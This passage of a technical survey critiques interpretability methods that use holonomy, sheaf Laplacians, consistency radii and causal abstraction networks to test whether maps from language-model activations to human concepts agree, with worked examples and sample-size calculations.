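| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.554 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after the strictest filter | 17 | 0.456 | 0.789 |
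| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 0.690 | 0.894 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 0.546 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, random axes | 84 | 1.002 | 1.045 |

Within Llama, the mean was highest at layer 4 (0.668) and lowest at layer 12 (0.430). It barely changed when Javidnia used different random seeds, and it stayed between 0.537 and 0.576 for atlases of 64 to 256 clusters with 16 or 32 axes each. The fall to 0.456 after filtering is hard to interpret, because the filter leaves a smaller network with different loops.

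### What the loop defect measures

Javidnia presents one result as a quantitative validation of the theory in a language model, but the result is an algebraic identity that holds for any matrices that preserve lengths and angles. After renaming along a spanning tree, the defects on the tree vanish, and each remaining link's defect matches the holonomy of its loop to within about one part in a million. The tree defects also vanish with random axes. The check confirms that the code multiplies matrices correctly but provides no evidence about the model.

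The range of the loop defect is also wrong. Javidnia gives it as 0 to 1, but expanding the definition gives

$$D^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(h)}{k},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(h)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace can be as low as $-k$, so $D$ can reach $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. For a random rotation in 32 dimensions the trace is close to 0 and $D$ is close to 1, which explains the last row of the table and its largest value of 1.045. A defect of 0.554 is what we would get if the loop turned every direction by about 46 degrees.

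A more serious problem is that the edge defects act in different charts. The defect of the link between $u$ and $v$ goes from $u$ to $v$ and back, so it acts within chart $u$, while the defect of the next link acts within chart $v$. Multiplying them treats each of the 32 axes of $u$ as the same-numbered axis of $v$, although these axes may be unrelated. A renaming changes each edge defect $g$ to $r_u\, g\, r_u^{-1}$, and the renamings of different charts no longer cancel around the loop.

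For example, three charts with two axes each could have edge defects of a quarter-turn to the left in chart 1, a quarter-turn to the right in chart 2 and no turn in chart 3. Their product is the identity, so the loop defect is 0. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, but reversing one axis in chart 2 changes that chart's defect to a quarter-turn to the left. The product becomes a half-turn, and the loop defect jumps to its maximum of $\sqrt 2$, although the activations have not changed. Multiplying the maps $Q$ alone would avoid this, because each one starts in the chart where the last one ended.

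The average over 84 loops may be less sensitive to the choice of axes than any single loop is, but it may mostly reflect mismatches on individual links. The mean mismatch between $Q$ and $P$ on a single link is about 0.285 on the scale of the loop defect. If we chain such mismatches in unrelated directions, $1 - D^2$ multiplies from link to link, and the expected defect is about 0.54 for a loop of four links and 0.59 for five. (This calculation isn't in Javidnia's paper.) The link mismatches alone could therefore account for a mean of 0.554. Here the pairs already disagree, unlike in the toy ring, where every pair translates perfectly and only the loop fails.

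These mismatches depend on how much each chart leaves out. If every chart kept all 3,072 dimensions of the space the activations share, $Q$ and $P$ would be the same change of axes, apart from fitting error, and every loop would close. The defects come from summarising each cluster by 32 numbers. They are still worth knowing about because interpretability researchers usually work with compact summaries.

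The comparison with random axes rules out only a weak alternative. Two random sets of 32 directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the comparison shows what a loop defect looks like when the charts have almost nothing in common. Finding out what the defect looks like when a single map is enough would require a similar run on artificial data for which such a map exists.

The numbers for single links also appear inconsistent. On Javidnia's scale for these, which does run from 0 to 1, the largest mismatch in the atlas is 0.374. But in a test that resamples the overlap data, one link of the unfiltered atlas averages about 0.70, worse than the typical 0.644 for random axes. This link could be one of the nine that Javidnia fitted but left out of the summary (192 fitted, 183 used), though the paper doesn't say so.

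These objections don't apply to the mismatch on a single link, because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes within each chart. Its median is 0.206 with principal components and 0.644 with random axes, and within Llama it is lowest at layer 12, as is the loop defect. This is reasonable evidence that a short list of directions fitted to one kind of text only partly carries over to neighbouring kinds. But none of the charts maps to a human concept, so the experiment doesn't show whether concepts such as "better" ever come back reversed after a trip around a loop.

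### Loops through paraphrases and layers

Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, start from pairs of sentences with the same meaning instead of from clusters. For example, they pair "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with a rewording of it, and record the activations for both at several layers. Each pair and each step between layers form a square. They ask whether moving up a layer and then switching to the paraphrase gives the same result as switching first and then moving up.

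The measure, called *harmonic mass*, is the share of the squared differences along the edges that circulates around squares, so no assignment of values to the corners can explain it. With 30 pairs, two layers and eight axes per layer, it ranged from 0.0001 in Mistral 7B to 0.079 in Llama 2 7B, while random differences would average 0.25. Grant and Wang also pushed the models' activations in random directions and counted how many facts the models could still recall. Models with higher harmonic mass tended to be more fragile (a rank correlation of 0.90), though there were only six models.

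It is doubtful that harmonic mass answers the question about squares. Let $R$ be the rotation that Grant and Wang fit to carry coordinates from the lower layer to the upper one, and let $d$ be the difference between the two paraphrases at the lower layer. From their definition of the edge values, the differences around a square add up to

$$(I - R)\,d.$$

The model's effect on the paraphrases at the upper layer cancels out. As Grant and Wang note, the mass is zero if $R = I$, and we can always make $R = I$ by rotating the axes of the upper layer. Layers form a chain without loops, so we can do this at every layer, just as we can rename along a spanning tree. The measure therefore depends on the choice of axes, like Javidnia's loop defect. The correlation with fragility may be real, but something other than failed squares would have to explain it.

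### Small loops around one input

Holonomy can also describe how a representation turns as an input changes gradually. The standard example is carrying an arrow over a globe from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, keeping the arrow flat on the surface and never twisting it. The arrow returns rotated by 90 degrees because the surface is curved.

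Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (ICLR 2026) apply the idea to image classifiers in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*. They move an image around a small circle of 12 points. At each step they find the rotation that best aligns the cloud of activations near one point with the cloud near the next, then they multiply the 12 rotations. They report that holonomy grows with the size of the circle and correlates with how well a classifier withstands attacks.

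In the published algorithm, however, both clouds contain the same activations, the nearest neighbours of the midpoint, with the same centre subtracted. Aligning a cloud with itself requires no rotation, so every step gives the identity and the holonomy is zero for any network. (If the cloud is completely flat in some directions, the algorithm's rotation in those directions is arbitrary.) Sevetlidis and Pavlidis prove that holonomy vanishes for linear networks, but their proof relies only on the clouds being equal, not on the network being linear.

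The reported numbers fit this reading. On a scale from 0 to 1, classifiers trained in four different ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, have values between 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. In control experiments on handwritten digits, a circle of radius zero gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ and a network without its nonlinear parts gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, so values of this size look like rounding error. If each end of a step gets its own neighbours, the value rises to 0.222, which the paper treats as an artefact. The fit is weaker when the image moves by single pixels. A network whose design disrupts shifts then has a value of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, hundreds of times higher than that of a network built to respect them. The algorithm as written should give zero here too, so the explanation would have to be flat clouds, rounding or a difference between the code and the paper.

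The link to accuracy under attack is also weak. The correlation of 0.94 comes from four averages, one for each training method, and depends heavily on a single classifier that gets only 12% of ordinary images right in a task with ten classes. Across the 20 individual classifiers, the correlation falls to a statistically insignificant 0.22 when ordinary accuracy is held fixed.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, uses a method without this flaw to measure small loops inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. The method moves an activation at layer 12 around a tiny circle, uses the response of layer 13 to carry a pair of directions along, and divides the resulting turn by the area of the circle. The turn grows with the square of the radius, as expected from curvature but not from rounding error.

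Richards, an independent researcher, had publicly predicted that loops would show more holonomy in planes spanned by meaningful directions, in this case features from a sparse autoencoder. But at 390 activations, planes spanned by two active features had about 25% less holonomy than planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature (95% interval roughly 14% to 36%). Richards leaves the cause open and lists distortions in how the method carries directions as one possibility. These loops measure curvature around a single activation and don't pass through charts whose labels could be compared.

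### Whether a network uses its loops

Even a real loop mismatch might not affect what a network does. Grover and Bourgerie test this in *sheaf neural networks*, which process graphs and learn a rotation for every link, so researchers can read a loop's holonomy, the net rotation around it, directly from the network. They train the network to count the triangles in a graph. Its three layers share the same rotations, so information can travel once around a triangle, and the network could in principle use the holonomy as a signal.

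Training produced holonomy. The average turn around a triangle was 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) after training on 30 graphs and 0.78 radians (about 45 degrees) after training on 3,000. Grover and Bourgerie then replaced the learned rotations without retraining the networks. They used nearby rotations that produce no net turn around any loop, the learned rotations shuffled among the links, or no rotations at all. With 1,000 training graphs, these changes raised the mean squared error by 1.53, 1.67 and 1.96, respectively. Always guessing the average gives an error of about 1 on this scale, so the networks depended on having the right rotation on each link.

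That still doesn't show that the networks used the loops. Making every loop close also changes the individual rotations, and shuffling does about as much damage. Networks with more holonomy didn't count better, and closing their loops didn't hurt their performance more. Networks trained without rotations could beat those that learned them, with an error of 0.18 after 3,000 graphs. A simple regression on the nodes' neighbour counts reached 0.05 after 30 graphs.

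## Measuring disagreement between approximate maps

Researchers fit abstraction maps to data, so the maps contain errors, and two of them rarely agree exactly. If we required exact agreement, we would reject almost every atlas, so we have to decide how much disagreement to allow and then work out what any larger disagreement means.

### Agreement within a tolerance

Suppose two charts score how conscious a patient is on a scale from 0 to 1. A map is *within tolerance* $\varepsilon$ if its score is never more than $\varepsilon$ from the correct one anywhere in its region. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a correct score of 0.65, chart 1 may return 0.60 and chart 2 may return 0.70. Neither chart is at fault, yet they differ by twice the tolerance. In general, if $\rho$ measures the distance between values and $\tau^*$ is the correct map,

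$$\rho\big(\tau_1(s), \tau_2(s)\big) \le \rho\big(\tau_1(s), \tau^*(s)\big) + \rho\big(\tau^*(s), \tau_2(s)\big) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

A difference of up to $2\varepsilon$ is therefore no evidence against either chart. A larger difference proves that at least one of them is outside its tolerance, but doesn't show which one. Agreement doesn't prove that either chart is accurate, because two charts fitted to the same mislabelled examples can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

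When the charts use different scales, we have to translate before comparing them, and the translation may magnify errors. If $t_{12}$ maps correct values to correct values and never stretches distances by more than a factor $K$, charts with tolerances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ may differ by up to $K\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ after translation. For example, translating from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-100 scale turns an error of 0.05 into an error of 5.

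For a yes-or-no concept, the tolerance has to be a rate. If each chart is wrong about at most 1% of the states in the overlap, the two disagree on at most 2% of them, since they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. These error rates have to be measured on the overlap itself. If the overlap makes up a tenth of a chart's region and contains all the chart's errors, a 1% error rate on the region means 10% on the overlap. Errors could easily be concentrated there, because overlaps often lie near the edge of a region, where a map may have had the least data.

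### When checking pairs is not enough

Wang's preprint also covers approximate explanations. For stateless ones, Wang relaxes the exact equation, so that the answer of the explanation $g$ may differ from the AI's summarised output by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\rho\big(g(j_I(i)),\, j_O(f(i))\big) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every input } i \text{ in the region}.$$

$g$ gives the same answer for all inputs with the same summary. So an approximate explanation exists exactly when, for each summary, one answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct output for every input with that summary.

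If $\varepsilon = 0$, we can check the regions in pairs, because the answer has to equal every correct output. Pairs are no longer enough once we allow some error. Wang's example has three inputs with the same summary, each in its own region. Their correct outputs are the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2:

$$(0, 0), \quad (2, 0), \quad (1, \sqrt{3}).$$

The point halfway between any two corners is at distance 1 from both, so a tolerance of 1 is enough for each pair. But the three pairs have different halfway points. The point that minimises the largest distance to the three corners is the centre of the triangle, which is $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.155$ from each. If the tolerance is 1.1, every pair of regions has a common explanation, but the three regions together have none.

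Helly's theorem, a 1923 result in geometry, limits how large the groups need to be. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The theorem applies to any finite collection of at least $d+1$ convex sets in $d$-dimensional space. If every $d+1$ of them have a point in common, then all of them do. For each region and summary, the acceptable answers form an intersection of balls of radius $\varepsilon$, which is convex. Wang concludes that if every group of $d+1$ regions has a common approximate explanation, so does the whole collection. For a single score, $d = 1$ and pairs are enough. For two scores, we need groups of three, since the triangle shows that pairs are not enough.

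For classifiers, the size of the groups we need to check depends on the output. A *hard* classifier returns one label. Two labels either match or don't, with no partial error to allow, so checking pairs is always enough. A *soft* classifier returns a probability for each of $k$ labels. These probabilities add up to 1, which leaves $k-1$ dimensions, so we need to check groups of $k$, which are pairs when there are only two labels.

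Suppose there are three labels, "recovers fully", "recovers partly" and "does not recover". Three regions each contain a patient with the same summary, but the correct output in each region assigns probability 1 to a different label. These outputs form a smaller version of Wang's triangle. A tolerance of about 0.71 reconciles any two of the regions, but reconciling all three requires about 0.82.

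The gap between pairs and larger groups is never very big. If every pair of regions can be reconciled at tolerance $\varepsilon$, no two correct outputs for the same summary are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. By Jung's theorem, another classical result, they all fit in one ball of radius

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2d}{d+1}}.$$

This is $1.155\,\varepsilon$ for two dimensions and less than $1.42\,\varepsilon$ for any number of dimensions, so a tolerance about 41% larger than the one for pairs is always enough for the whole collection. (This step isn't in Wang's preprint.) We can also avoid testing every group separately by finding the smallest ball that contains all the correct outputs for a summary, which is a standard optimisation problem. With twenty regions and ten labels, there would otherwise be 184,756 groups of ten to test.

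As Wang notes, the theorem concerns the worst error on any input, whereas researchers usually score probes by their average error. An average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.01 on every input, or an error of 1 on 1% of inputs and none on the rest. So we can't determine $\varepsilon$ from a probe's average error.

### The consistency radius

Wang's test checks whether a joint explanation could exist, but engineers who combine sensor readings want to know how badly the values they already have fit together. Robinson (2016), in *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration*, defines the *consistency radius* to measure this. Each source reports a value, and each quantity that several sources share also has a recorded value. Each report implies a value for the shared quantity, and the consistency radius is the largest distance between an implied value and the recorded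 one.

If the shared record for the two consciousness scores of 0.60 and 0.70 is 0.65, the radius is 0.05. If someone filled in the record by copying chart 1, it is 0.60 and the radius is 0.10. The diameter, which is the largest difference between any two of the three numbers, is 0.10 in both cases. *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces* (Robinson, 2018) shows that the diameter is always at least the radius and at most twice the radius. The record of 0.60 reaches the lower limit, and the record of 0.65 reaches the upper limit. This is the same factor of two as between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, except that the radius is measured from the recorded value instead of the correct one.

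The radius also gives a lower bound on how much the values must change to become consistent. If the radius is $c$ and the computations never stretch distances by more than a factor $K$, at least one value must change by at least $c/(1+K)$. In the example with the copied record, $K = 1$ and $c = 0.10$, so some value must change by at least 0.05. Setting all three values to 0.65 achieves this minimum.

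Robinson tested the idea on a simulated search for a crashed airliner, using a flight plan, radar, a satellite image and two radio direction finders. With only ordinary measurement errors, the radius was 15.7 km. In a second run, it was only 11.6 km even though one direction finder had a bias of 2 degrees. A third run kept the bias and added a wrong record of the aircraft's velocity, which raised the radius to 152 km. A large radius is a useful warning, but a source can still be faulty when the radius is small. The separate comparisons were more informative than their maximum, because the unusually large errors in the second run all involved the biased direction finder, making it identifiable as the cause.

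Robinson's later paper makes this kind of search systematic with the *consistency filtration*, which lists the parts of the system that are consistent to within each level of allowed disagreement. As we lower the level, the parts with the worst disagreements drop out first. Robinson proves that small changes in the data, such as those from slight measurement noise, cause only small changes in the radius and the filtration.

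Neither tool gives the radius we should expect from noise alone. Dietz and Robinson (2026) turn the radius into a statistical test in *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures*, a chapter for a book about conscious experience. We choose a probability distribution for the reports, assuming the model is right and only ordinary noise is present. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a radius at least as large as the observed one.

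Suppose that each chart's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.042, and noise alone produces a difference of 0.10 or more about 2% of the time. A difference that large is suspicious for a patient chosen in advance, but unremarkable as the largest among a hundred patients. For $m$ patients, we can divide each squared difference by its variance and add the results. If the differences are only noise, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom.

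Two details in the chapter need correcting. Dietz and Robinson state that the best shared record gives a radius of half the distance between two sources, which is true only if the distances are combined by taking the maximum. They usually take the square root of the sum of squares instead, which gives a radius of 0.071 rather than 0.05 for scores of 0.60 and 0.70. They also apply the chi-squared distribution to the sum of both sources' squared distances from the shared record. This is exact only if the record has no noise, because any noise in it affects both distances. Comparing the two charts directly avoids this problem.

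The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of overlaps. Ten charts that all overlap one another form 45 pairs. If we test each pair at the 5% level and there is no real disagreement, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%, assuming the tests are independent. A common correction is to divide the level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.1% for each pair. Dietz and Robinson point out that we can instead use the version of the radius based on the maximum. It exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one comparison does, so its distribution already accounts for the number of comparisons.

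### Testing an overlap

To look for disagreement between two charts of a neural network, we could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the charts, the translation between them and the tolerance before looking at any test data.
2. Draw states from the overlap, leaving out any that helped to fit either chart.
3. For each state $s$, choose an intervention $I$ that both charts permit, and carry it out on the network. Doing nothing counts as one of the interventions.
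4. Apply both maps to the resulting state, translate, and count a disagreement if the values differ by more than the tolerances allow.
5. For each chart, also compare $\tau(I(s))$ with the coarse model's prediction, $\omega(I)(\tau(s))$. This tests whether the chart holds there at all.

The interventions are essential, because charts like the heartbeat and EEG maps disagree in their overlap only when someone forces a monitor.

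If the charts disagree on a share $p$ of the overlap, $n$ independent states all miss the disagreement with probability $(1-p)^n$. To see a 1% disagreement at least once with 95% probability, we need

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or about 300 states. If only 1% of the data fall in the overlap, we have to draw about 30,000 states to get those 300. As a rule of thumb, a disagreement rate of $p$ on an overlap that holds a share $q$ of the data takes about $3/(pq)$ states. Checking three charts on the states they all share can be far more expensive. If those states make up 0.01% of the data, the same test takes about 3 million.

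If 300 states from the overlap produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Measuring a rate takes more data than detecting it. We need about 9,500 states to estimate a rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points.

Testing interventions requires even more states. Suppose the charts share 20 interventions and disagree under only one of them, on 1% of states. If we pick interventions at random, we need about 6,000 states from the overlap, or about 300 per intervention, to be likely to find the disagreement.

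These figures assume independent states. In a language model, the maps may agree at all the neighbouring words of a document or disagree at all of them. In the extreme case, 300 states from 30 documents provide only as much information as 30 independent states. Writing prompts designed to produce states in the overlap can save effort and is enough to show that a disagreement exists, but the disagreement rate then describes those prompts and not the model's normal use.

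### Fitting noise, bad regions and real clashes

A disagreement beyond the tolerance may be fitting noise, meaning that one of the maps would have come out differently with another sample of training data. To check, we can refit each chart several times on fresh data. If two refits of the same chart disagree on 3% of the overlap, noise explains most of a 4% disagreement between charts 1 and 2, but not most of a 12% disagreement.

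A *permutation test* makes the comparison precise. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) uses one to compare two samples of points, and the same method works for refitted charts. We measure the gap between the refits of chart 1 and those of chart 2, then shuffle the labels "chart 1" and "chart 2" among the refits and measure the gap again. If $b$ out of $B$ shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

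$$\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

The test is valid for any number of shuffles, as long as every arrangement of the labels would be equally likely if there were no real difference. With five refits of each chart there are only 252 arrangements, and swapping the two groups leaves the gap unchanged, so we can't expect a p-value much below 0.8%. Each refit also needs its own data. Refits that resample a single dataset share its peculiarities, and these would appear in the test as a real difference between the charts.

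Noise also shrinks as the training data grow, typically halving with four times as much data, while a real difference remains. *SEAM* (N'guessan and Kim, 2026), a framework for checking whether scientific models of neighbouring regions fit together, describes a similar contrast. Two numerical solvers with different grids disagree slightly at their shared boundary, and the gap closes as the grids become finer. The gap remains if the solvers assume different physical coefficients.

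Some evidence suggests that disagreement inside real language models affects their output. Grant and Wang removed the activation coordinates that vary most between paraphrases, and in nine models this changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as removing equally variable control coordinates. But the experiment didn't compare two maps between a model and human concepts.

If one region is too large, the disagreements should cluster near its border or under particular interventions. N'guessan and Kim give the example of two models of seasonal demand, each accurate in its own season. Both have to extrapolate at the change of season, and the gap between their predictions there is unrelated to how accurate they are within their seasons.

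The patient example can fail in the same way, because real sedation comes in degrees. Suppose the region for the EEG map includes everyone below a certain dose of sedative. We test 300 patients in the overlap and find 12 disagreements, 10 of them among the 60 patients closest to the limit. The disagreement rate is 17% near the limit and below 1% elsewhere, so the limit is probably too high. Step 5 of the procedure can confirm this, since the EEG map's own predictions should then also fail near the limit. After lowering the limit, we need to test the new region on fresh patients, because a region drawn to exclude known disagreements will always look good on the patients used to draw it.

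The disagreement is real if it persists after refitting and occurs throughout the overlap, and if both charts pass their own tests there. The most likely explanation is then that the charts use one name for two concepts. For example, the people who labelled the data for chart 1 may have called a patient conscious only if the patient responded to others, while chart 2's labellers also counted patients who were dreaming. More data would make this disagreement clearer, because each chart would reproduce its own labellers' usage more accurately.

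When a disagreement has several possible causes, N'guessan and Kim test each one by checking whether the changes it allows can remove the disagreement. If a sensor has drifted, for example, correcting that sensor's readings alone should remove the whole disagreement. If no correction does, the data rule out this explanation. For charts, the corresponding changes would be adjusting a map within its fitting error, shrinking a region, or splitting a concept in two. More than one explanation may pass the test, and if only changing everything at once removes the disagreement, N'guessan and Kim record the cause as unresolved. Their nineteen experiments use simulations and data on traffic, rivers, air quality and electric power, so the method is still only a proposal for maps to human concepts.

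## Computing consistency over a network of maps

Ten charts that all overlap one another have 45 pairs and 36 independent loops to check. If the charts' values are numbers and the translations between charts are linear, one system of linear equations covers every pair and loop. Its solutions are the consistent assignments of values, and the same equations measure how inconsistent any other assignment is.

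### Cellular sheaves and their energy

Draw a graph with a node for each chart and an edge for each overlap. A *cellular sheaf* on this graph consists of

- a vector space at each node, which contains the chart's possible values,
- a vector space on each edge, in which the values of the two charts can be compared, and
- a linear *restriction map* $F_{v,e}$ from the space at each node $v$ to the space on each edge $e$ that meets it.

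For example, chart 1 may score consciousness from 0 to 1 and chart 2 from 0 to 100. If the edge uses the scale from 0 to 1, chart 1's restriction map leaves its score unchanged and chart 2's divides by 100. Mapping both charts into a common space is more flexible than translating one chart into the other, because it also works if the charts share only a coarser description.

Let $x$ be a choice of value for every chart. On an edge $e$ between charts $u$ and $v$, the disagreement is

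$$(\delta x)_e = F_{v,e}\,x_v - F_{u,e}\,x_u,$$

and $x$ is a global section if this is zero on every edge. The *energy* of $x$ adds up the squared disagreements:

$$E(x) = \sum_e \lVert(\delta x)_e\rVert^2 = x^{\mathsf T} L\,x, \qquad L = \delta^{\mathsf T}\delta.$$

The matrix $L$ is the *sheaf Laplacian*. Grant and Wang credit the theory of its eigenvalues to a 2019 paper by Hansen and Ghrist. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the global sections are exactly the solutions of $Lx = 0$.

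Suppose that three charts form a path, with chart 2 in the middle. All three use the same scale, so every restriction map is the identity, and their scores for one patient are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = (0.4-0.2)^2 + (0.9-0.4)^2 = 0.29.$$

Most of the energy, 0.25, comes from the edge between charts 2 and 3.

### Diffusion

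*Diffusion* reduces the energy by repeatedly moving each chart's value towards those of its neighbours:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \eta L x,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $\eta = 0.25$, the first step changes the scores to 0.25, 0.475 and 0.775, and the energy falls to about 0.14. On each edge, one chart gains exactly what the other loses, so the sum of the scores stays at 1.5. The process can only stop when all three scores are equal, so it ends at 0.5 everywhere.

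The energy is now zero, even if 0.9 was the right score. In that case, diffusion has reduced the errors of charts 1 and 2 from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.4, but raised chart 3's error from 0 to 0.4. The fact that averaging produces agreement doesn't show that it is a good remedy.

In general, if the steps are small enough, diffusion ends at the global section closest to the starting values. Which section is closest depends on the units. If two charts score a patient 0.2 and 0.4 on the same scale, diffusion gives both a score of 0.3. If the second chart reports its score as 40 out of 100, the result is about 0.4 and 40. The second chart hardly moves because a change of 10 points on its scale counts as a hundred times larger than the equivalent change of 0.1 on the other. Anyone who runs diffusion therefore has to decide first how much a unit of change in each chart should count.

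### The sign-reversing ring

In the ring of three charts whose labels come back reversed, let a positive number stand for "better" and a negative number for "worse". Two of the translations keep the sign and the third reverses it, so a global section has to satisfy

$$x_1 = x_2, \qquad x_2 = x_3, \qquad x_3 = -x_1.$$

Together these give $x_1 = -x_1$, so all three values are zero. The Laplacian shows the same thing without anyone having to follow the loop:

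$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 4. The smallest is 1, so the energy is always at least $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, and only the zero assignment has zero energy. Diffusion from any starting point therefore brings every chart to zero, which means "neither better nor worse". The charts then agree perfectly, but they have lost the distinction they were supposed to represent. For this reason, it is worth checking both the final energy and how much of the original variation remains after diffusion.

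Representing labels by numbers can also produce global sections that don't correspond to any labelling. Suppose we write "better" as $(1, 0)$ and "worse" as $(0, 1)$, so that the reversing translation swaps the two coordinates. The ring now has a nonzero global section, with $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in every chart. This section doesn't label any state, though we could read it as "better or worse with equal probability". For charts with discrete values, the solutions of $Lx = 0$ include every consistent labelling, but may also include vectors that aren't labellings.

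### Networks of causal models

D'Acunto and Battiloro put probability distributions on the graph in place of numbers. Each node represents a subject with its own causal model and holds the distributions that the model predicts with and without interventions. Each edge represents an abstraction that two subjects share. In this framework, the question of which causal model is true is ill-posed.

D'Acunto and colleagues develop a special case, the *causal abstraction network*. Each node holds a *mixture causal model*, which is a set of causal models together with hidden variables that determine which of them is active. In practice, the data at the node are a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted combination of several bell-shaped distributions. A link joins a fine model $i$ to a coarse model $j$ if every coarse variable is a weighted sum of its own separate group of fine variables. A matrix $V$ describes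 the link. Its transpose $V^{\mathsf T}$ abstracts fine states into coarse ones, $V$ embeds coarse states among the fine ones, and the condition

$$V^{\mathsf T} V = I$$

ensures that embedding a coarse state and then abstracting it returns the original.

When two fine variables have equal weight, the coarse variable can be their sum divided by $\sqrt2$. The fine state $(3, 1)$ then maps to a coarse value of about 2.83, which maps back to $(2, 2)$.

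In a causal abstraction network, each edge holds a copy of the finer model's space instead of a shared abstraction. The fine model's restriction map is the identity and the coarse model's is $V$. This choice can make the energy positive even when the coarse model is a perfect abstraction. For example, if the fine model has values 3 and 1 and the coarse one has 2.83, the edge comparison is between $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, so the energy is 2. Comparing at the coarse level would give zero.

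D'Acunto and colleagues measure the comparison at the coarse level separately and call it *smoothness*. It is the sum, over all links, of the distance between the coarse distribution and the abstraction of the fine one. Every global section is perfectly smooth, but the converse does not hold. They prove that in a global section, the covariance matrices of all the models have the same nonzero eigenvalues, component by component, so the fine models cannot contain variation that is missing from the coarsest one.

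A global section of such a network is therefore a much stronger requirement than an atlas, which only requires a finer chart to translate into a coarser one. An AI's detailed model, when linked to a model in human concepts, would normally fail this requirement even if the abstraction map were perfect, because the AI's model contains detail that the concepts leave out. Smoothness is the more useful measure for linking the two.

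### When a global section exists and diffusion finds it

The definition of a causal abstraction network already requires that two chains of abstractions between the same two models give the same map. D'Acunto and colleagues then prove the following for a connected network whose coarsest model has $h$ variables:

- The network is consistent, meaning that embedding and then abstracting along any route returns the original, exactly when $V^{\mathsf T}V = I$ on every link.
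- A consistent network has a global section, apart from the trivial one with every variable fixed at zero, exactly when $Lx = 0$ has a nonzero solution. Here $L$ is a Laplacian built from the matrices $V$.
- The solutions form a space of at most $h$ dimensions. It has all $h$ dimensions exactly when chains of embeddings lead from the coarsest model to every other model.
- If a global section exists, diffusion converges to one as long as each model keeps some of its own distribution at every step.

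Diffusion here mixes distributions instead of averaging values. Mixing a score that is certainly 0.2 with one that is certainly 0.4 gives a score that is 0.2 half of the time and 0.4 the other half, but never 0.3. Even simple Gaussians become mixtures after one step, so the framework needs mixtures. On the path of three charts, with every weight split equally, each chart ends with a probability of ¼ on 0.2, ½ on 0.4 and ¼ on 0.9. The middle chart counts double because it has two links. The final mean is 0.475, compared with 0.5 for ordinary diffusion on the same charts and scores.

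The weights can change the outcome much more than this. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that a controller outside the network could set the weights to keep a suspicious agent from influencing the others, or to make the others follow a favoured agent. The convergence theorem guarantees agreement whichever agent the controller favours.

In one of their examples, a model with three variables is linked to two models with two variables each. Both coarse models start as exact abstractions of the fine one, so the network is perfectly smooth from the beginning. Yet after 100 steps of diffusion, each model's distribution has collapsed onto a line. The coarse models describe different planes in the three-dimensional space, and the line is where these planes intersect. Forcing the two coarse models to match has removed most of their content, even though both were correct summaries of the same system.

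### Learning the network

D'Acunto and colleagues also propose an algorithm that finds the links and their matrices from the distributions, without causal graphs, interventional data or joint observations from several agents. It requires specifying in advance which fine variables belong to which coarse variable.

1. Sort the models from the most variables to the fewest.
2. For each pair, compare the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices. If the fine model has $\ell$ variables with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \le \dots \le \lambda_\ell$, and the coarse model has $h$ variables with eigenvalues $\kappa_1 \le \dots \le \kappa_h$, a link requires $\lambda_i \le \kappa_i \le \lambda_{i+\ell-h}$ for every $i$. Discard pairs that fail.
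3. For each remaining pair, search for the matrix $V$ that brings the abstraction of the fine distribution as close as possible to the coarse one. Alternate between improving $V$ and improving the matching between the components of the two mixtures.
4. Accept the link if the remaining distance is below a small tolerance.
5. Skip any pair whose link follows from links already found, since an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction.

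For example, a fine model with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 5 can't have a coarse model with eigenvalues 1.5 and 6, because an abstraction that satisfies $V^{\mathsf T}V = I$ can't have more variance in any direction than the fine model's maximum, which is 5 here. The search in step 3 can get stuck in a poor solution, so the algorithm repeats it from several random starting points.

The first synthetic tests used single links from 12 variables to 2, 4 or 6, with 30 random maps for each size. The algorithm brought the distributions close together in every setting, but with only 2 coarse variables the map it found was often further from the true one, because more maps then produce nearly the same distribution. When a map discards a lot of detail, a good match between distributions is therefore weak evidence that the map is correct.

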